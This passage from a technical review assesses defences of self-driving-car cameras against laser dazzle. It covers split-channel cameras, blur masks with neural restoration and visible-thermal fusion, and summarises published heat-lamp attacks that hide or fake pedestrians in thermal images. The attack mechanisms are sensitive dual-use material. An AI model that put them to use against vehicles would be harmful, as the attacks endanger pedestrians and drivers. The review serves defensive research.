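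At every wavelength measured from 470 to 695 nanometres, at least one channel of the Fraunhofer camera admitted less than a millionth of the light. The separation between channels falls almost to zero around 500 nanometres, where all three block the light about equally, so Ritt and colleagues are not quite right to equate this blocking with a separation of more than 60 dB across the whole range. The camera is still safe around 500 nanometres because none of its sensors receives much of the laser light.

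Under the cube-root law, a millionfold reduction in the laser light reaching the sensor makes the saturated spot 100 times narrower. A laser bright enough to saturate even one pixel in the protected channel might damage the sensor in an unprotected channel, since damage can begin at about a million times the saturation level.

The camera then has to combine its three pictures. A simple average would keep the laser's white patch as a pale haze. Suppose a coat has values of 60 and 70 in the blue and green channels, the road has 90 and 100, and the laser has pushed both the coat and the road to 255 in the red channel. The averages are 128 and 148, a difference of 20. The software of Ritt and colleagues leaves out any pixel above 250, which gives 65 and 95, a difference of 30. If a pixel exceeds 250 in all three channels, the software treats the light as natural, such as sunlight, and keeps the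 pixel.

The researchers gave the camera the triangle-recognition test with triangles of five sizes. Dazzle noticeably affected recognition of only the two smallest. They also calculated structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the dazzled picture with a clean one and equals 1 when the two are identical. The camera's score stayed high apart from a dip at an intermediate laser brightness, whereas the scores of two standard cameras with the same type of sensor clearly fell as the laser got brighter. Two of the four laser colours had no noticeable effect on the new camera because they fell in the gaps between its channels.

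The failures came mostly from the software's test for saturation. Triangle recognition was worst where laser light had disturbed the picture without pushing pixels above 250. In an outdoor trial with a green laser, about half of the overexposed green image stayed below that limit, so the software mixed it into the fused picture. The threshold has to be chosen to suit the sensor. Counting saturated pixels in the fused picture would have missed the problem, because the software removes them.

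The three-channel camera normally produces a black-and-white picture, because losing one channel badly distorts the colours. A two-channel version from 2020 solves this with filters that each pass several narrow bands. Both channels have a colour sensor and receive some blue, green and red light, so if a laser saturates one channel, the other still provides a colour picture. The channels are separated by 60 to 80 dB within the bands, but by less where the bands meet. In SSIM tests with four laser colours, both split-channel cameras preserved more of a test pattern than the commercial three-sensor camera, which did better than single-sensor cameras.

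These results are good evidence that splitting the light preserves image structure when a laser of one colour dazzles the camera. They don't show how many pedestrians or signs a car would recognise, because the tests didn't include a classifier for road scenes.

A laser source that emits a suitable wavelength for each channel, or a broadband source, can defeat the two-channel camera. In a later outdoor trial, some two-colour combinations affected both channels, and a broadband source jammed the camera. With two colours, the less affected channel alone sometimes gave a better picture than the fused image. Visible-thermal fusion carries the same risk, since combining a damaged image with a good one can give a less useful result than the good one alone.

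Ritt and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't know which bands a camera uses. That helps for a single prototype, but the bands of a mass-produced car camera would be hard to keep secret, since anyone could buy the camera and measure them. NUBURU's planned multi-colour devices also make an attack with several wavelengths more plausible than it would be with handheld pointers.

The split-channel camera is larger, heavier and more expensive than a standard one, and its sensors need accurate alignment. The measured channels transmit about 53% to 68% of the light in their bands and lose the light between those bands. A longer exposure can compensate, but it makes each sensor easier to dazzle.

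### Masks that spread the laser light

An optical mask instead spreads the laser's energy over more pixels. In *Learning to See Through Dazzle*, the mask acts like a transparent plate of uneven thickness, delaying some parts of the incoming light more than others. The lens then forms a pattern of half rings rather than a small spot. The laser's energy covers many hundreds of pixels, and its peak brightness falls by a factor of 1,000.

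The mask does the same to every other point of light in the scene, so the whole picture is blurred even when there is no laser. A neural network has to restore it in three stages. The first reduces noise, fills in saturated areas and extends the borders of the picture. The second reverses the blur by deconvolution, and the third combines and refines the results. The first and third stages are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The training objective rewards images that look real, and it includes other terms that reward closeness to the original.

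A simplified form of the deconvolution step is

B = S · H* / (|H|² + N)

where *S* is the recorded detail at a given fineness, *H* is the mask's effect on it, *H** is the complex conjugate of *H*, *N* is the relative strength of the noise and *B* is the estimate of the original. If the mask keeps half the contrast (*H* = 0.5) and *N* is 0.01, the formula restores about 96% of the detail. If it keeps only 1% of the contrast, the formula restores about 1%, because amplifying it any further would mostly amplify noise. Some detail can therefore vanish before a laser appears.

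More recent work on masks largely concerns this compromise. *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems* explains that the axicon mask, an established type, reduces some detail to zero contrast, which makes the blur harder to reverse. The paper favours a cubic mask, whose blur changes little with the object's distance. *Sinusoidal phase mask for balancing laser suppression* (2026) proposes another shape and reports a favourable balance between suppression and detail in simulation and experiment.

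*Learning to See Through Dazzle* describes a network trained on simulated pictures made from 10,000 photographs, with lasers of up to two million times the saturation level. The version that did best on most measures had an average SSIM of 0.87 in simulation. On a real laboratory scene, photographed once without a laser and once with a laser about 10,000 times the saturation level, its average fell to 0.64, while a simpler version scored 0.80 in both simulation and experiment. The more elaborate networks left ghostly laser patterns in the picture, probably because their training did not include reflections inside the lens.

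One scene is very little evidence, and the laboratory laser was only a hundredth as strong as the one in the headline claim of a million times saturation. The laser and the lighting also shared a single wavelength, 633 nanometres. The system could restore 25 pictures a second, but only at 256 by 256 pixels. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide in a picture 1,000 pixels across would shrink to about 13 pixels at that size.

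Peng and colleagues extended the method to light from 400 to 700 nanometres in *Learning to See Through Flare*. They let a network design the mask and trained it together with the restoration network. The mask's training objective adds two ratios:

(laser with mask / laser without mask) + (scene without mask / scene with mask)

The first falls as the mask weakens the laser, and the second rises if the mask also dims the scene. After this joint stage, they froze the mask and trained only the restoration network on 100,000 photographs, using the same range of laser strengths as before but adding flare from dirt, scratches and grease on the lens.

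The new system reduced the average error in the restored pictures by 10.1% compared with the half-ring mask. Its improvement in laser suppression is less clear, because the paper gives the average as fivefold in the text and 100-fold in a caption. All of these results come from simulation. Adding dirt and scratches may not solve the problem of the ghosts found earlier in the laboratory, since they probably came from reflections inside the lens.

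Some related designs aim mainly to prevent damage. *Development of a sensor hardened against laser damage independent of wavelength* (Henrichsen, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) describes a sensor placed slightly out of focus, which leaves room for a light-limiting filter where the laser is most concentrated. *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image Reconstruction* (2025) also uses deliberate defocus, then reconstructs a sharp picture. Preventing damage allows a camera to work again once the laser is gone, but doesn't by itself help a car recognise a pedestrian while the laser is on.

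### Is restored detail recovered or invented?

How much of the picture software can recover depends on whether the pixels saturated. With the half-ring mask, a laser at 500 times the saturation level peaks at only half that level on the sensor. If the scene adds too little light to saturate any pixels, they all still contain usable information, and deconvolution can recover much of the picture. At a million times the saturation level, the peak is still 1,000 times too bright, and the network has to fill in the clipped area. If the laser strengths used in training were spread evenly up to two million times saturation, only about one in 2,000 was below 1,000 times, so almost all the training pictures had some clipping.

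Suppose two scenes are identical except that one contains a pedestrian, and the laser makes the sensor's readings the same for both. A restoration network that gives one output for each input must then produce the same picture for both scenes, and that picture will be wrong for at least one of them, however realistic it looks.

The mask may still preserve some information about a pedestrian behind the saturated patch. It spreads light from each point over a wide area, so some of the pedestrian's light may land on pixels outside the patch, and the network could use it to recover part of the pedestrian. A restored picture can look convincing whether or not this has happened. A direct test would place different objects behind the same saturated patch and check whether the restored pictures differ in ways that match the objects.

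Both papers on restoration score how closely whole pictures match the originals, and neither measures success by whether a classifier recognises the objects in them. Such scores can miss the loss of an important object. A pedestrian 50 by 150 pixels fills only 1.25% of a picture 1,000 by 600 pixels, so a network could erase her and still score well if it restored the rest.

### Coverage, cost and failure

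The table compares the options for a car that needs to keep recognising its surroundings while a laser is on.

| Option | Laser wavelengths covered | Cost in normal use | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | The chosen band | Some light and colour | A dazzled visible picture |
| Three-channel camera | Usually any single visible wavelength; measured from 470 to 695 nm | Size, alignment, light and normally colour | Any channel that the laser has not saturated |
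| Two-channel camera | Most single visible wavelengths; weaker where bands meet | Size, alignment and light | One colour picture, unless both channels saturate |
| Mask in *Learning to See Through Dazzle* | 633 nm | Blur in every picture, and computing to remove it | A blurred picture with missing or invented areas |
| Mask by Peng and colleagues | 400 to 700 nm, in simulation only | Blur in every picture, and computing to remove it | A blurred picture with missing or invented areas |
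| Thermal camera | Visible lasers, if its optics block them | A second camera, special lenses, alignment and training data | The visible camera, which may be dazzled |

The thermal camera has the strongest physical case for detecting the pedestrian at the crossing. It can be designed without knowing the laser's colour, it is useful on dark nights even when there is no laser, and its failure doesn't affect the visible image, provided that the fusion software can ignore a bad thermal image. A split-channel camera is better for a speed-limit sign because it can preserve the printed number. A car could carry both, but its software would then have to align several sensors and determine which are reliable.

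## Does combining visible and thermal images keep recognition working?

When a laser dazzles a car's visible camera, a thermal camera helps only if the fusion software gives enough weight to the unaffected thermal image. Nobody seems to have published a test of this that dazzles the visible camera with a real laser and counts what the combined system still recognises.

The closest work comes from defence research. *Visible laser dazzle* (2016) is an overview of SET-198, a NATO research group that dazzled cameras and people in the laboratory and outdoors. The group used automatic character recognition in its tests and studied how the effect of dazzle changed with the laser's wavelength and power and with the type of camera. Combining visible and thermal cameras was not among its main topics. The Fraunhofer trials of split-channel cameras also used real lasers, but all the channels recorded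 visible light.

The evidence for visible-thermal fusion under dazzle is indirect. Most of it comes from images that researchers took in the dark or degraded digitally, and the most detailed study pairs the camera with radar instead of a thermal sensor.

### How a white patch spreads through a network

In early fusion, the network's first layer mixes colour and thermal values. Suppose one of its filters finds edges by comparing neighbouring pixels. It multiplies the difference in each of the three colour channels by 0.3 and the difference in the thermal channel by 0.1, then adds the results. At the edge of the pedestrian's coat, each colour differs from the road by 40 and the thermal value by 60:

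clear view: 3 × 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42

If a white patch covers both the coat and the road, the colour differences vanish:

dazzled view: 3 × 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 60 = 6

The filter still responds to the thermal edge, but at only a seventh of the usual strength. At the rim of the patch, where white (255) meets road (90), the same filter gives 3 × 0.3 × 165, or about 149, so the false edge is about 25 times as strong as the real one. A network with more weight on the thermal channel would do better, but training on clear daytime pictures tends to give the colour channels more weight.

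In middle fusion, the thermal branch computes its features separately, so they reach the merging layers undamaged. In the visible branch, the damage spreads because each layer combines small neighbourhoods of the previous layer. After ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, a feature depends on a square of 21 by 21 pixels and can be wrong even if only one corner of that square is white. The merging layers combine the visible and thermal features using weights suited to two undamaged images.

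In late fusion, separate models process the visible and thermal images, so dazzling the visible camera does not affect the thermal prediction. *Research on Multi-Modal Fusion Detection Method for Low-Slow-Small UAVs* (2025), a study of drone detection, describes late fusion as highly fault-tolerant and early fusion as poor at handling a missing image. However, in late fusion neither model can use clues from the other image, and the two predictions may conflict.

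When both cameras work, middle fusion often does best. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that middle fusion detected pedestrians more accurately than a single camera, early fusion or late fusion, by day and by night. The training images came from Lynred, a maker of thermal sensors. The ranking can change with the task, since a drone study found that simple four-channel early fusion beat late fusion.

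We can't tell from these rankings which design is best once one image is ruined, because the design that performs best with two good images may also depend most on having both. Average scores can also hide the value of a second camera. NavInfo's *Does Thermal Data Make The Detection Systems More Reliable?*, a company summary of research on training visible and thermal networks together, calls the overall gain in accuracy "nominal" and says the benefit comes in rare, very difficult cases. It mentions glare as a reason for the work but gives no result for it.

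### When one of two sensors fails

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how five published fusion models perform when one sensor goes wrong and the other keeps working. They used nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by cars with cameras, radar and laser scanners. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in three dimensions, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the picture. All five models combine camera and radar features inside the network.

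The researchers applied eight disturbances to the camera images. Gaussian, median and bilateral blur imitated a dirty lens, and vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational blur imitated motion. The eighth was the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. They altered the radar data by giving points false distances, adding false points or removing real ones. They applied each disturbance at three strengths and attacked only one sensor at a time.

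The table compares each model's undisturbed score with its worst result. For the detectors, the score is mAP, which in nuScenes depends on the distance between predicted and true centres rather than on box overlap. For the other models, it is the mean error in distance.

| Model | Measure | Worst of eight camera disturbances | Worst of three radar disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP, higher is better | 0.363 to 0.270 (−26%) | 0.380 to 0.365 (−4%) |
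| CRN | mAP, higher is better | 0.473 to 0.353 (−25%) | 0.575 to 0.530 (−8%) |
| RC-PDA (more accurate version) | Error, lower is better | 0.831 to 2.851 (+243%) | 0.884 to 1.069 (+21%) |
| Cam&mmWave | Error, lower is better | 2.037 to 10.786 (+430%) | 2.037 to 2.307 (+13%) |
| DORN | Error, lower is better | 2.384 to 10.799 (+353%) | 2.258 to 2.637 (+17%) |

Four of the models have different starting scores in the camera and radar tests, so only the changes in score are comparable. Spoiling the camera image did far more harm than spoiling the radar data, even though the radar worked normally throughout the camera tests.

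Mild disturbances were often enough to reduce performance. The weakest vertical blur cut RADIANT's score from 0.363 to 0.290 and raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251%. The same blur raised DORN's error by 104% and that of the better version of RC-PDA by 48%, although the paper quotes the 251% figure as if it applied to distance estimation in general.

The detectors' scores stop falling quite early. RADIANT scored 0.272 under both medium and the strongest vertical blur, possibly because Zhou and colleagues disturbed only the front camera's images, whereas nuScenes cars have six cameras facing in all directions. If the score counts objects on every side, the five untouched cameras would limit its fall, and the loss directly ahead of the car could be much greater than a quarter.

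Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the design of the models. An image supplies features for every part of the scene, but radar supplies them only for scattered points. The detectors usually propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but if the image yields no proposal for a pedestrian, the model also discards the real radar points that fall on her. A visible-thermal system built in the same way could discard a warm, upright shape in the thermal image because dazzle had whited out that part of the visible image.

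The study concludes that fusion alone does not guarantee robustness, and its results support this for the five models. How far the results apply to dazzle is uncertain. Blur and lens distortion spread or shift the information in an image, while saturation destroys it. A thermal camera also supplies a full image, so a network may learn to use it more than these models use radar. The study has no camera-only baseline, so it cannot show how much radar helped.

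### Do thermal images withstand corruption better?

Noise, blur, uneven lighting and camera shake can degrade a picture, as a dazzling laser can. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, simulated these problems and compared their effects on visible and infrared images. Their collection contains 32,040 image pairs of birds and distant drones, most of them only 8 to 16 pixels across. They applied seven kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

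Raghavan and colleagues did not run a detector. They cut out each target at its known position, resized the cut-out to 24 by 24 grey pixels and reduced it to eight numbers that captured its main variations. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the birds and another to the drones, and calculated

error bound = ½ · e^(−D)

where *D* is the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions lie. If they coincide, *D* is zero and the bound is 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss. As they separate, the bound approaches zero. If the fitted distributions were exactly right, the best possible classifier using those eight numbers would make no more errors than the bound.

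At the highest severity, the bound rose on average from 0.148 to 0.280 for visible images and from 0.162 to 0.214 for infrared images. These figures describe the overlap between fitted distributions, not detection accuracy. A real detector would also have to find the target and would use different features.

Most of the difference comes from the three kinds of noise, which raised the visible bound by an average of 0.194 and the infrared bound by 0.041. The other four disturbances raised the visible bound by an average of 0.086 and the infrared bound by 0.060, though Gaussian blur did slightly more harm to the infrared images. The results give some reason to expect thermal images to keep more information in noisy conditions. But none of the seven disturbances reproduces a saturated spot, so the results add little to the physical argument about lasers.

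The same analysis shows how easy it is to overstate the benefit of fusion. For targets 12 to 16 pixels across, the bound was 0.148 for visible images, 0.198 for infrared and 0.046 for both together. But the combined version used 16 numbers, while each single camera used eight. When Raghavan and colleagues limited the combined version to four numbers from each camera, its bound was 0.140, barely better than the visible camera alone. Entering the eight visible numbers twice lowered the visible camera's bound from 0.148 to 0.127, although the copy contained no new information.

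### Two cameras that disagree

Late fusion illustrates the central difficulty. Suppose a pedestrian is present. The dazzled visible camera gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 and "no pedestrian" 0.98, while the thermal camera gives 0.90 and 0.10. The car brakes if the combined probability of "pedestrian" exceeds 0.5.

Averaging the two gives 0.46, so the car drives on.

Multiplying them is the standard method if the cameras make independent errors and the two classes are equally common. The software multiplies the probabilities for each class, then divides by the total so that they again add up to 1:

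0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

This is even worse than the average. The visible camera gives odds of 49 to 1 against a pedestrian, which outweigh the thermal camera's 9 to 1 in favour.

A reliability weight *w* can reduce the visible camera's influence. If *v* and *t* are the visible and thermal probabilities of a pedestrian, the combined probability is

p = v^w · t / (v^w · t + (1 − v)^w · (1 − t))

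With *w* = 1, this is plain multiplication. With *w* = 0, the visible camera has no influence and the combined probability is 0.90. At *w* = 0.25, the visible camera's odds shrink from 49:1 to about 2.6:1, and the combined probability is about 0.77. The car brakes at any weight below about 0.56.

The weight of 0.25 works here only because we already know that the visible camera is wrong. Suppose instead that the visible camera has a clear view of an empty road and correctly gives 0.02, while steam from a drain leads the thermal camera to give 0.90. These are the same probabilities as before, so the same weight gives 0.77 and the car brakes unnecessarily. No formula that uses only these two probabilities can distinguish the two situations, so the car needs other evidence of whether the visible camera is reliable.

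If *d* is the probability that the visible camera is dazzled, given everything the car knows, and a dazzled camera's answer carries no information, then

p = 0.90 · d + 0.16 · (1 − d)

At *d* = 0.1, the result is about 0.23, and at *d* = 0.9 it is about 0.83. The car should be at least 46% sure of the dazzle before it brakes at the 0.5 threshold. (In practice, the threshold should be lower, since hitting a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily.)

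The problem could also be solved if the visible classifier output 0.5 whenever the image doesn't show whether a pedestrian is present. Plain multiplication would then give 0.90 without any weight. But ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such outputs. A classifier trained on many road scenes without a person-shaped outline, all labelled "no pedestrian", may well give the same label to a white patch.

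### Judging the picture by the light level

Many fusion systems use brightness to decide how much each camera should count. Sachdeva, Ganeshkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking*, built a simple example, a motorised mount that follows coffee mugs with a visible and a thermal camera. Its software aligns the two images and blends them:

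blended image = α · visible + (1 − α) · thermal

The researchers trained 33 detectors, one for each combination of 11 blends and three light levels. A light meter measures the ambient light, and the software loads the detector chosen for that level. The choice takes into account each detector's average confidence in "mug" and how consistent that confidence was across mugs of six colours.

| Light level | Thermal alone | Visible alone | Blend the system chooses |
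|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 lux | 0.309 | 0.923 | 0.928 (80% visible) |
| 10 to 1,000 lux | 0.335 | 0.799 | 0.920 (90% visible) |
| Below 10 lux | 0.567 | 0.254 | 0.710 (40% visible) |

In bright light, adding the thermal image made almost no difference. The larger gain in dim light came almost entirely from a yellow mug that the visible-only detector handled badly. For the other five mugs, the average rose only from 0.907 to 0.916. The result in darkness is more convincing, because the blend did better than the thermal camera alone for five of the six mugs and about the same for the sixth.

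These scores are mean confidences, not accuracies. They average over only the frames in which the detector found something, so they can stay high even if it misses the mug in many others. The study is reasonable evidence that the best blend depends on the light, but detecting mugs about 0.9 metres away is very different from detecting pedestrians on a road.

A light meter would be a poor guide to laser dazzle, because weighting by brightness wrongly assumes that the extra light means a better visible picture. At dusk, a narrow beam might enter the camera but miss the meter, which would still read dim light. The software would then give the ruined visible picture a 90% share of the blend. If the beam also hit the meter, the software might treat the scene as bright and reduce that share to 80%. Inside a fully saturated patch, a thermal difference of 60 levels would shrink to 6 levels with a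 90% visible share, or 12 with 80%.

*Research on Multi-Modal Fusion Detection Method for Low-Slow-Small UAVs* describes a more elaborate version, in which a small network sets the weights from the light level, the weather, the time of day and each detector's average confidence in the current image. Low confidence could be a sign that a laser has disturbed one of the cameras. However, dazzle can also make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, as in the example of the false "barrier".

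### Learning which picture to use

A network can also estimate reliability from the images themselves. Mazhar, Babuška and Kober (2021), in *GEM*, developed a detector that weights the features from each sensor by its estimated reliability. They designed it for harsh lighting and for when one sensor degrades more than the other. They report better results than earlier methods on a public set of visible and thermal road images. The work is relevant to laser dazzle, but good results on these images don't show that the weights would respond correctly to a laser.

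*LER-YOLO* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about how such weights behave. Its detector finds small drones in visible and infrared images that don't line up exactly. It shifts the visible features to match the infrared ones, then estimates how reliable the match is at each point. Three small sub-networks, or experts, process the result. One favours the visible image, one favours the infrared image and the third combines them. A router sets each expert's weight.

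During training, one part of the objective sets the reliability score *R* by comparing the two sets of features:

R · (difference between the features) − λ · log R

where *λ* is a small constant. Taken alone, this expression is smallest when *R* equals *λ* divided by the difference, so the score is high where the visible features resemble the infrared ones. A white patch would probably lower it, which is what we want. But the score measures agreement, not picture quality. If the infrared image were the faulty one, the detector would still use it as the reference and rate the visible image as unreliable.

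On clean test images, Hou and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 89.7% at 50% overlap, compared with 80.7% for the visible camera alone and 81.2% for infrared alone. A version with the same alignment but fixed fusion reached 87.8%.

The reliability scores may not have produced this gain. Without them, the version with three experts scored 89.2%, and the difference is within the variation between training runs. Adding the scores to fixed fusion lowered the result to 87.2%. In two further sets of tests, the detector averaged only 87.6% and 87.8% with its default settings, no better than fixed fusion.

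The router's weights also changed very little with the scene:

| Scene | Images | Visible expert | Infrared expert | Combining expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 1,393 | 29.2% | 33.0% | 37.8% |
| Dark | 242 | 28.9% | 33.2% | 37.9% |
| Strong backlight | 39 | 28.8% | 32.7% | 38.5% |

Strong backlight is the closest of these conditions to dazzle, but it reduced the visible expert's weight by less than half a percentage point. The average reliability score around the target was slightly higher than in daytime. This is weak evidence because there were only 39 backlit images, and the visible pictures may still have been useful. Still, such a small adjustment gives little reason to expect that the detector would ignore a picture that had turned white.

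### When the pictures don't line up

Fusion inside a network depends on matching features from the same place, so misalignment can remove the advantage of a more sophisticated design. Hou and colleagues shifted the visible image while leaving the infrared image in place. With a 5-pixel shift, their detector's score fell from 89.7% to 87.3%, the same as fixed fusion. At 40 pixels, both scored 85.8%. This was still better than infrared alone, although both scored lower on the stricter measure of box position.

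Raghavan and colleagues divide the shift between paired images by the size of the target, because the same shift matters more for a distant drone than for a nearby pedestrian. A 5-pixel shift is about 35% of the width of a 14-pixel drone but 10% of the width of a 50-pixel pedestrian. Among 264 of their image pairs, about one in six had an estimated shift larger than the target. When they added random shifts of up to 12 pixels in each direction, the combined features kept 84% of their advantage over the better single camera, measured by the same error bound as before.

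Dazzle could make it harder to align the visible and thermal images. Software that aligns them by comparing their contents has nothing to compare inside the white patch the laser creates, and it might treat the edge of the patch as part of the scene. If the cameras are in fixed positions, the software can instead use measurements made in advance, which a laser doesn't change. That works less well if vibration moves the cameras or if objects are at very different distances.

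### Training with one picture missing

Designers can also prepare a network for a failed camera through modality dropout, which means removing one of the images from some training examples. If the visible image is blank in one example out of five and the correct answer is still "pedestrian", the network has to learn to recognise pedestrians from the thermal image alone. Without such examples, it may not learn to do this, because a clear visible image is usually enough.

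Sachdeva and colleagues mention two detectors that take this kind of approach. FMPFNet, designed for aerial images, uses dropout to rely less on visible images in low light. The other, by Tian and colleagues, is trained on artificially degraded images to prepare for one camera being badly impaired or missing. Zhou and colleagues also recommend dropout for camera-radar systems, along with weights that change when the sensors disagree, but they have not tested either proposal.

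Dropout commonly replaces the whole image with zeros, which is a poor imitation of dazzle. A network can easily recognise a blank image, but dazzle may leave half the image intact and cover the rest with a white spot, a pale haze or stripes, all with misleading edges. A network could therefore learn to ignore a black image and still respond wrongly to a white patch.

Training with realistic simulated dazzle should therefore work better, if the simulation includes the camera's own saturation, scatter and image processing. The network should also learn to discount the visible image only where the laser has dazzled it. If the laser covers the left half of the picture, the right half may still show the colour of a traffic light, which the thermal camera can't detect. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest separate weights for each region of the scene.

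Some training examples must also have a missing or damaged thermal image. If only the visible image is ever missing or damaged in training, the network may learn to rely on the thermal camera in every difficult case, including when an attacker has disturbed the thermal image instead.

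## Can the thermal camera be disrupted as well?

A thermal camera helps a car whose visible-light camera is dazzled only if the thermal image is still good. *Reducing Phantom Braking in ADAS with Thermal-Fused AI*, a web page by FLIR, a leading maker of thermal cameras, assumes that it is, saying the thermal sensor can still provide "a stable heat signature" if glare degrades the visible image. That assumption is reasonable for low sun or a green laser, but less so if someone tries to disrupt the thermal camera too.

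Bhupathiraju and colleagues tried to disrupt three thermal cameras with an ordinary heat lamp, whose long-wave infrared radiation people cannot see. The cameras were the FLIR Boson, which they class as an automotive camera, the InfiRay T2S, for robots, and the XK-C130, for drones. They assume an attacker who has no access to the camera's hardware, its firmware or the detection model, but who knows how the camera processes its images, partly from published manuals.

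### Three ways for heat to spoil the picture

The first weakness is in equalization, which normally gives more shades of grey to the temperatures that occur most often. When the temperatures in view are very widely spread, the camera can stop doing this and divide the range evenly instead. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the T2S then followed a simple formula:

grey value = 0.83 · 255 · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

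Here *x* is a pixel's raw value, and *x_min* and *x_max* are the lowest and highest raw values in the picture. A heat source raises *x_max*. Suppose the raw values at the crossing run from 6,500 to 7,500, with the road at 6,800 and the pedestrian at 7,300. Their grey values are about 63 and 169, a difference of 106. If a hot object raises the maximum to 14,500, the grey values fall to about 8 and 21. The difference is then 13, so the pedestrian almost disappears from the model's input even though she is as warm as before.

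Laser dazzle hides only what lies behind the white patch, whereas this effect dims the whole thermal picture. The researchers measured the same loss wherever the pedestrian stood. However, the raw data still contain the full difference of 500 levels between her and the road, so better processing inside the camera could make her visible again, which it could not do if the pixels were saturated.

With two other common equalization methods, detectors that used only thermal images still missed between 66% and 87% of pedestrians in simulated attacks.

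Non-uniformity correction is the second weakness. In a camera without a shutter, the estimate of each pixel's drift behaves like a running average:

new estimate = ω · latest value + (1 − ω) · old estimate

For the T2S, *ω* was about 0.2, so each update moves the estimate about a fifth of the way towards the latest value. If a hot object stays in one part of the picture, the camera counts some of the object's heat as sensor drift and subtracts it. The camera keeps subtracting after the object has gone, leaving a dark patch until the next correction. A patch shaped like a person can make a detector report a pedestrian, possibly minutes after the attacker has left.

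The third weakness is internal reflection in the lens. In a visible camera, these reflections usually take the shape of the lens opening. In a thermal camera, the lens's round opening and special materials preserve the shape of the source, so a person-shaped heat source can produce a ghost image of a person elsewhere in the picture.

### Fused detectors with one bad image

To test sensor fusion, Bhupathiraju and colleagues recorded the lamp's effects with the Boson and added them digitally to thermal images from FLIR's public driving dataset. They left the matching visible images unchanged, so the fused detectors always had one undamaged image.

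They tested Faster R-CNN, an established detector that they adapted for early fusion, and DAMSDet, a 2024 middle-fusion model that selects among the features of the two images. Before the attacks, both models had an mAP@50 of at least 0.94 for pedestrians. The table gives the strongest effect reported for each attack.

| Weakness | Measure | Fused Faster R-CNN | DAMSDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalization | Fall in mAP@50 for pedestrians | 0.80 | 0.31 |
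| Equalization | Fall in mAP@50 for cars | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Non-uniformity correction | Images with a false pedestrian | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| Lens reflection | Images with a false pedestrian | 91.1% | 98.0% |

The result for the fused Faster R-CNN in the first row is the most worrying. A thermal-only version of the same detector started at 0.73 and fell below 0.1 under attack. Adding the visible images raised the starting score to at least 0.94, so they clearly contained useful information about pedestrians. Yet the fused model fell to around 0.14 under attack, little better than the thermal-only version. The camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested similarly made large errors when one sensor was disturbed, even though the other worked normally.

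Car detection suffered much less. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect that pedestrians usually stand out more in thermal images than in visible ones, and that the models had therefore come to depend on the thermal image to detect them. They don't report a score for a visible-only detector on the same pictures, which would have shown how many pedestrians a model could find without the thermal image.

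Fusion helped against the dark patches left by faulty correction. At their most effective, those patches fooled thermal-only detectors in 91% to 100% of images, compared with 56% to 70% for the fused models. Fusion hardly helped against lens reflections, perhaps because a reflection is bright and dominates the features the model selects.

The exact figures are uncertain. The code released with the paper lists scores of 0.24 and 0.55 after the equalization attack, but applying the falls in the table to a starting score of 0.94 gives about 0.14 and 0.63. The instructions for the code also give DAMSDet's false-detection rate for the correction attack as 56% in one place and 43.6% in another. These add up to about 100%, so one of them may be the share of images *without* a false pedestrian. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding, but anyone comparing the two models closely should rerun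 the code.

### Trusting the thermal camera when the visible one is poor

Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest that lens reflections fooled DAMSDet so often because the model prioritises thermal features, on the assumption that visible images are of little use in bad light. A bright false pedestrian in the thermal image then counts for more than the empty road in the visible one.

Their results support this only weakly. The fused Faster R-CNN has no such selection step, but reflections still fooled it in 91.1% of images, so the preference could account for a difference of about seven percentage points. In the other two pedestrian tests, DAMSDet did better than the fused Faster R-CNN. Repeating the test with the selection step switched off would give clearer evidence.

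The problem isn't specific to DAMSDet. A defence against dazzle needs this preference, because the car has to rely on the thermal camera when the visible picture turns white. Suppose a reflection leads the thermal model to give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.95, while a clear visible image of the empty road gives 0.02. Multiplying the two and normalising gives about 0.28, and the car drives on. If the software has discarded the visible image because of dazzle, the probability stays at 0.95 and the car brakes unnecessarily. If instead a real pedestrian has faded from the thermal image, discarding the dazzled picture leaves only the thermal camera, which misses her too.

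The researchers did not test dazzle and heat together, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. Attacking two cameras at once is also harder than attacking one. But passing a dazzle test by switching to the thermal camera is not evidence that a fusion system can cope with both attacks at once.

### What happened on the road

The outdoor tests used real cameras, a real lamp and the researchers themselves as pedestrians. In one part of the tests, the cameras were on a car driving at 40 km/h. All the detectors used only thermal images, so the results apply to the component a dazzled car would depend on, not to a fused system. The ranges in the table cover the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8.

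| Camera | Real pedestrian missed (equalization) | False pedestrian reported (correction) |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | At least 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | At least 83.6% |

In a stationary test at night without the lamp, all three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time, so the lamp very probably caused the misses. Daylight made little difference to the equalization attack. The XK-C130 resisted it better, possibly because its maker uses a different, unpublished equalization method. Bhupathiraju and colleagues give a lower figure, 73%, for the T2S in their conference slides and don't explain the difference.

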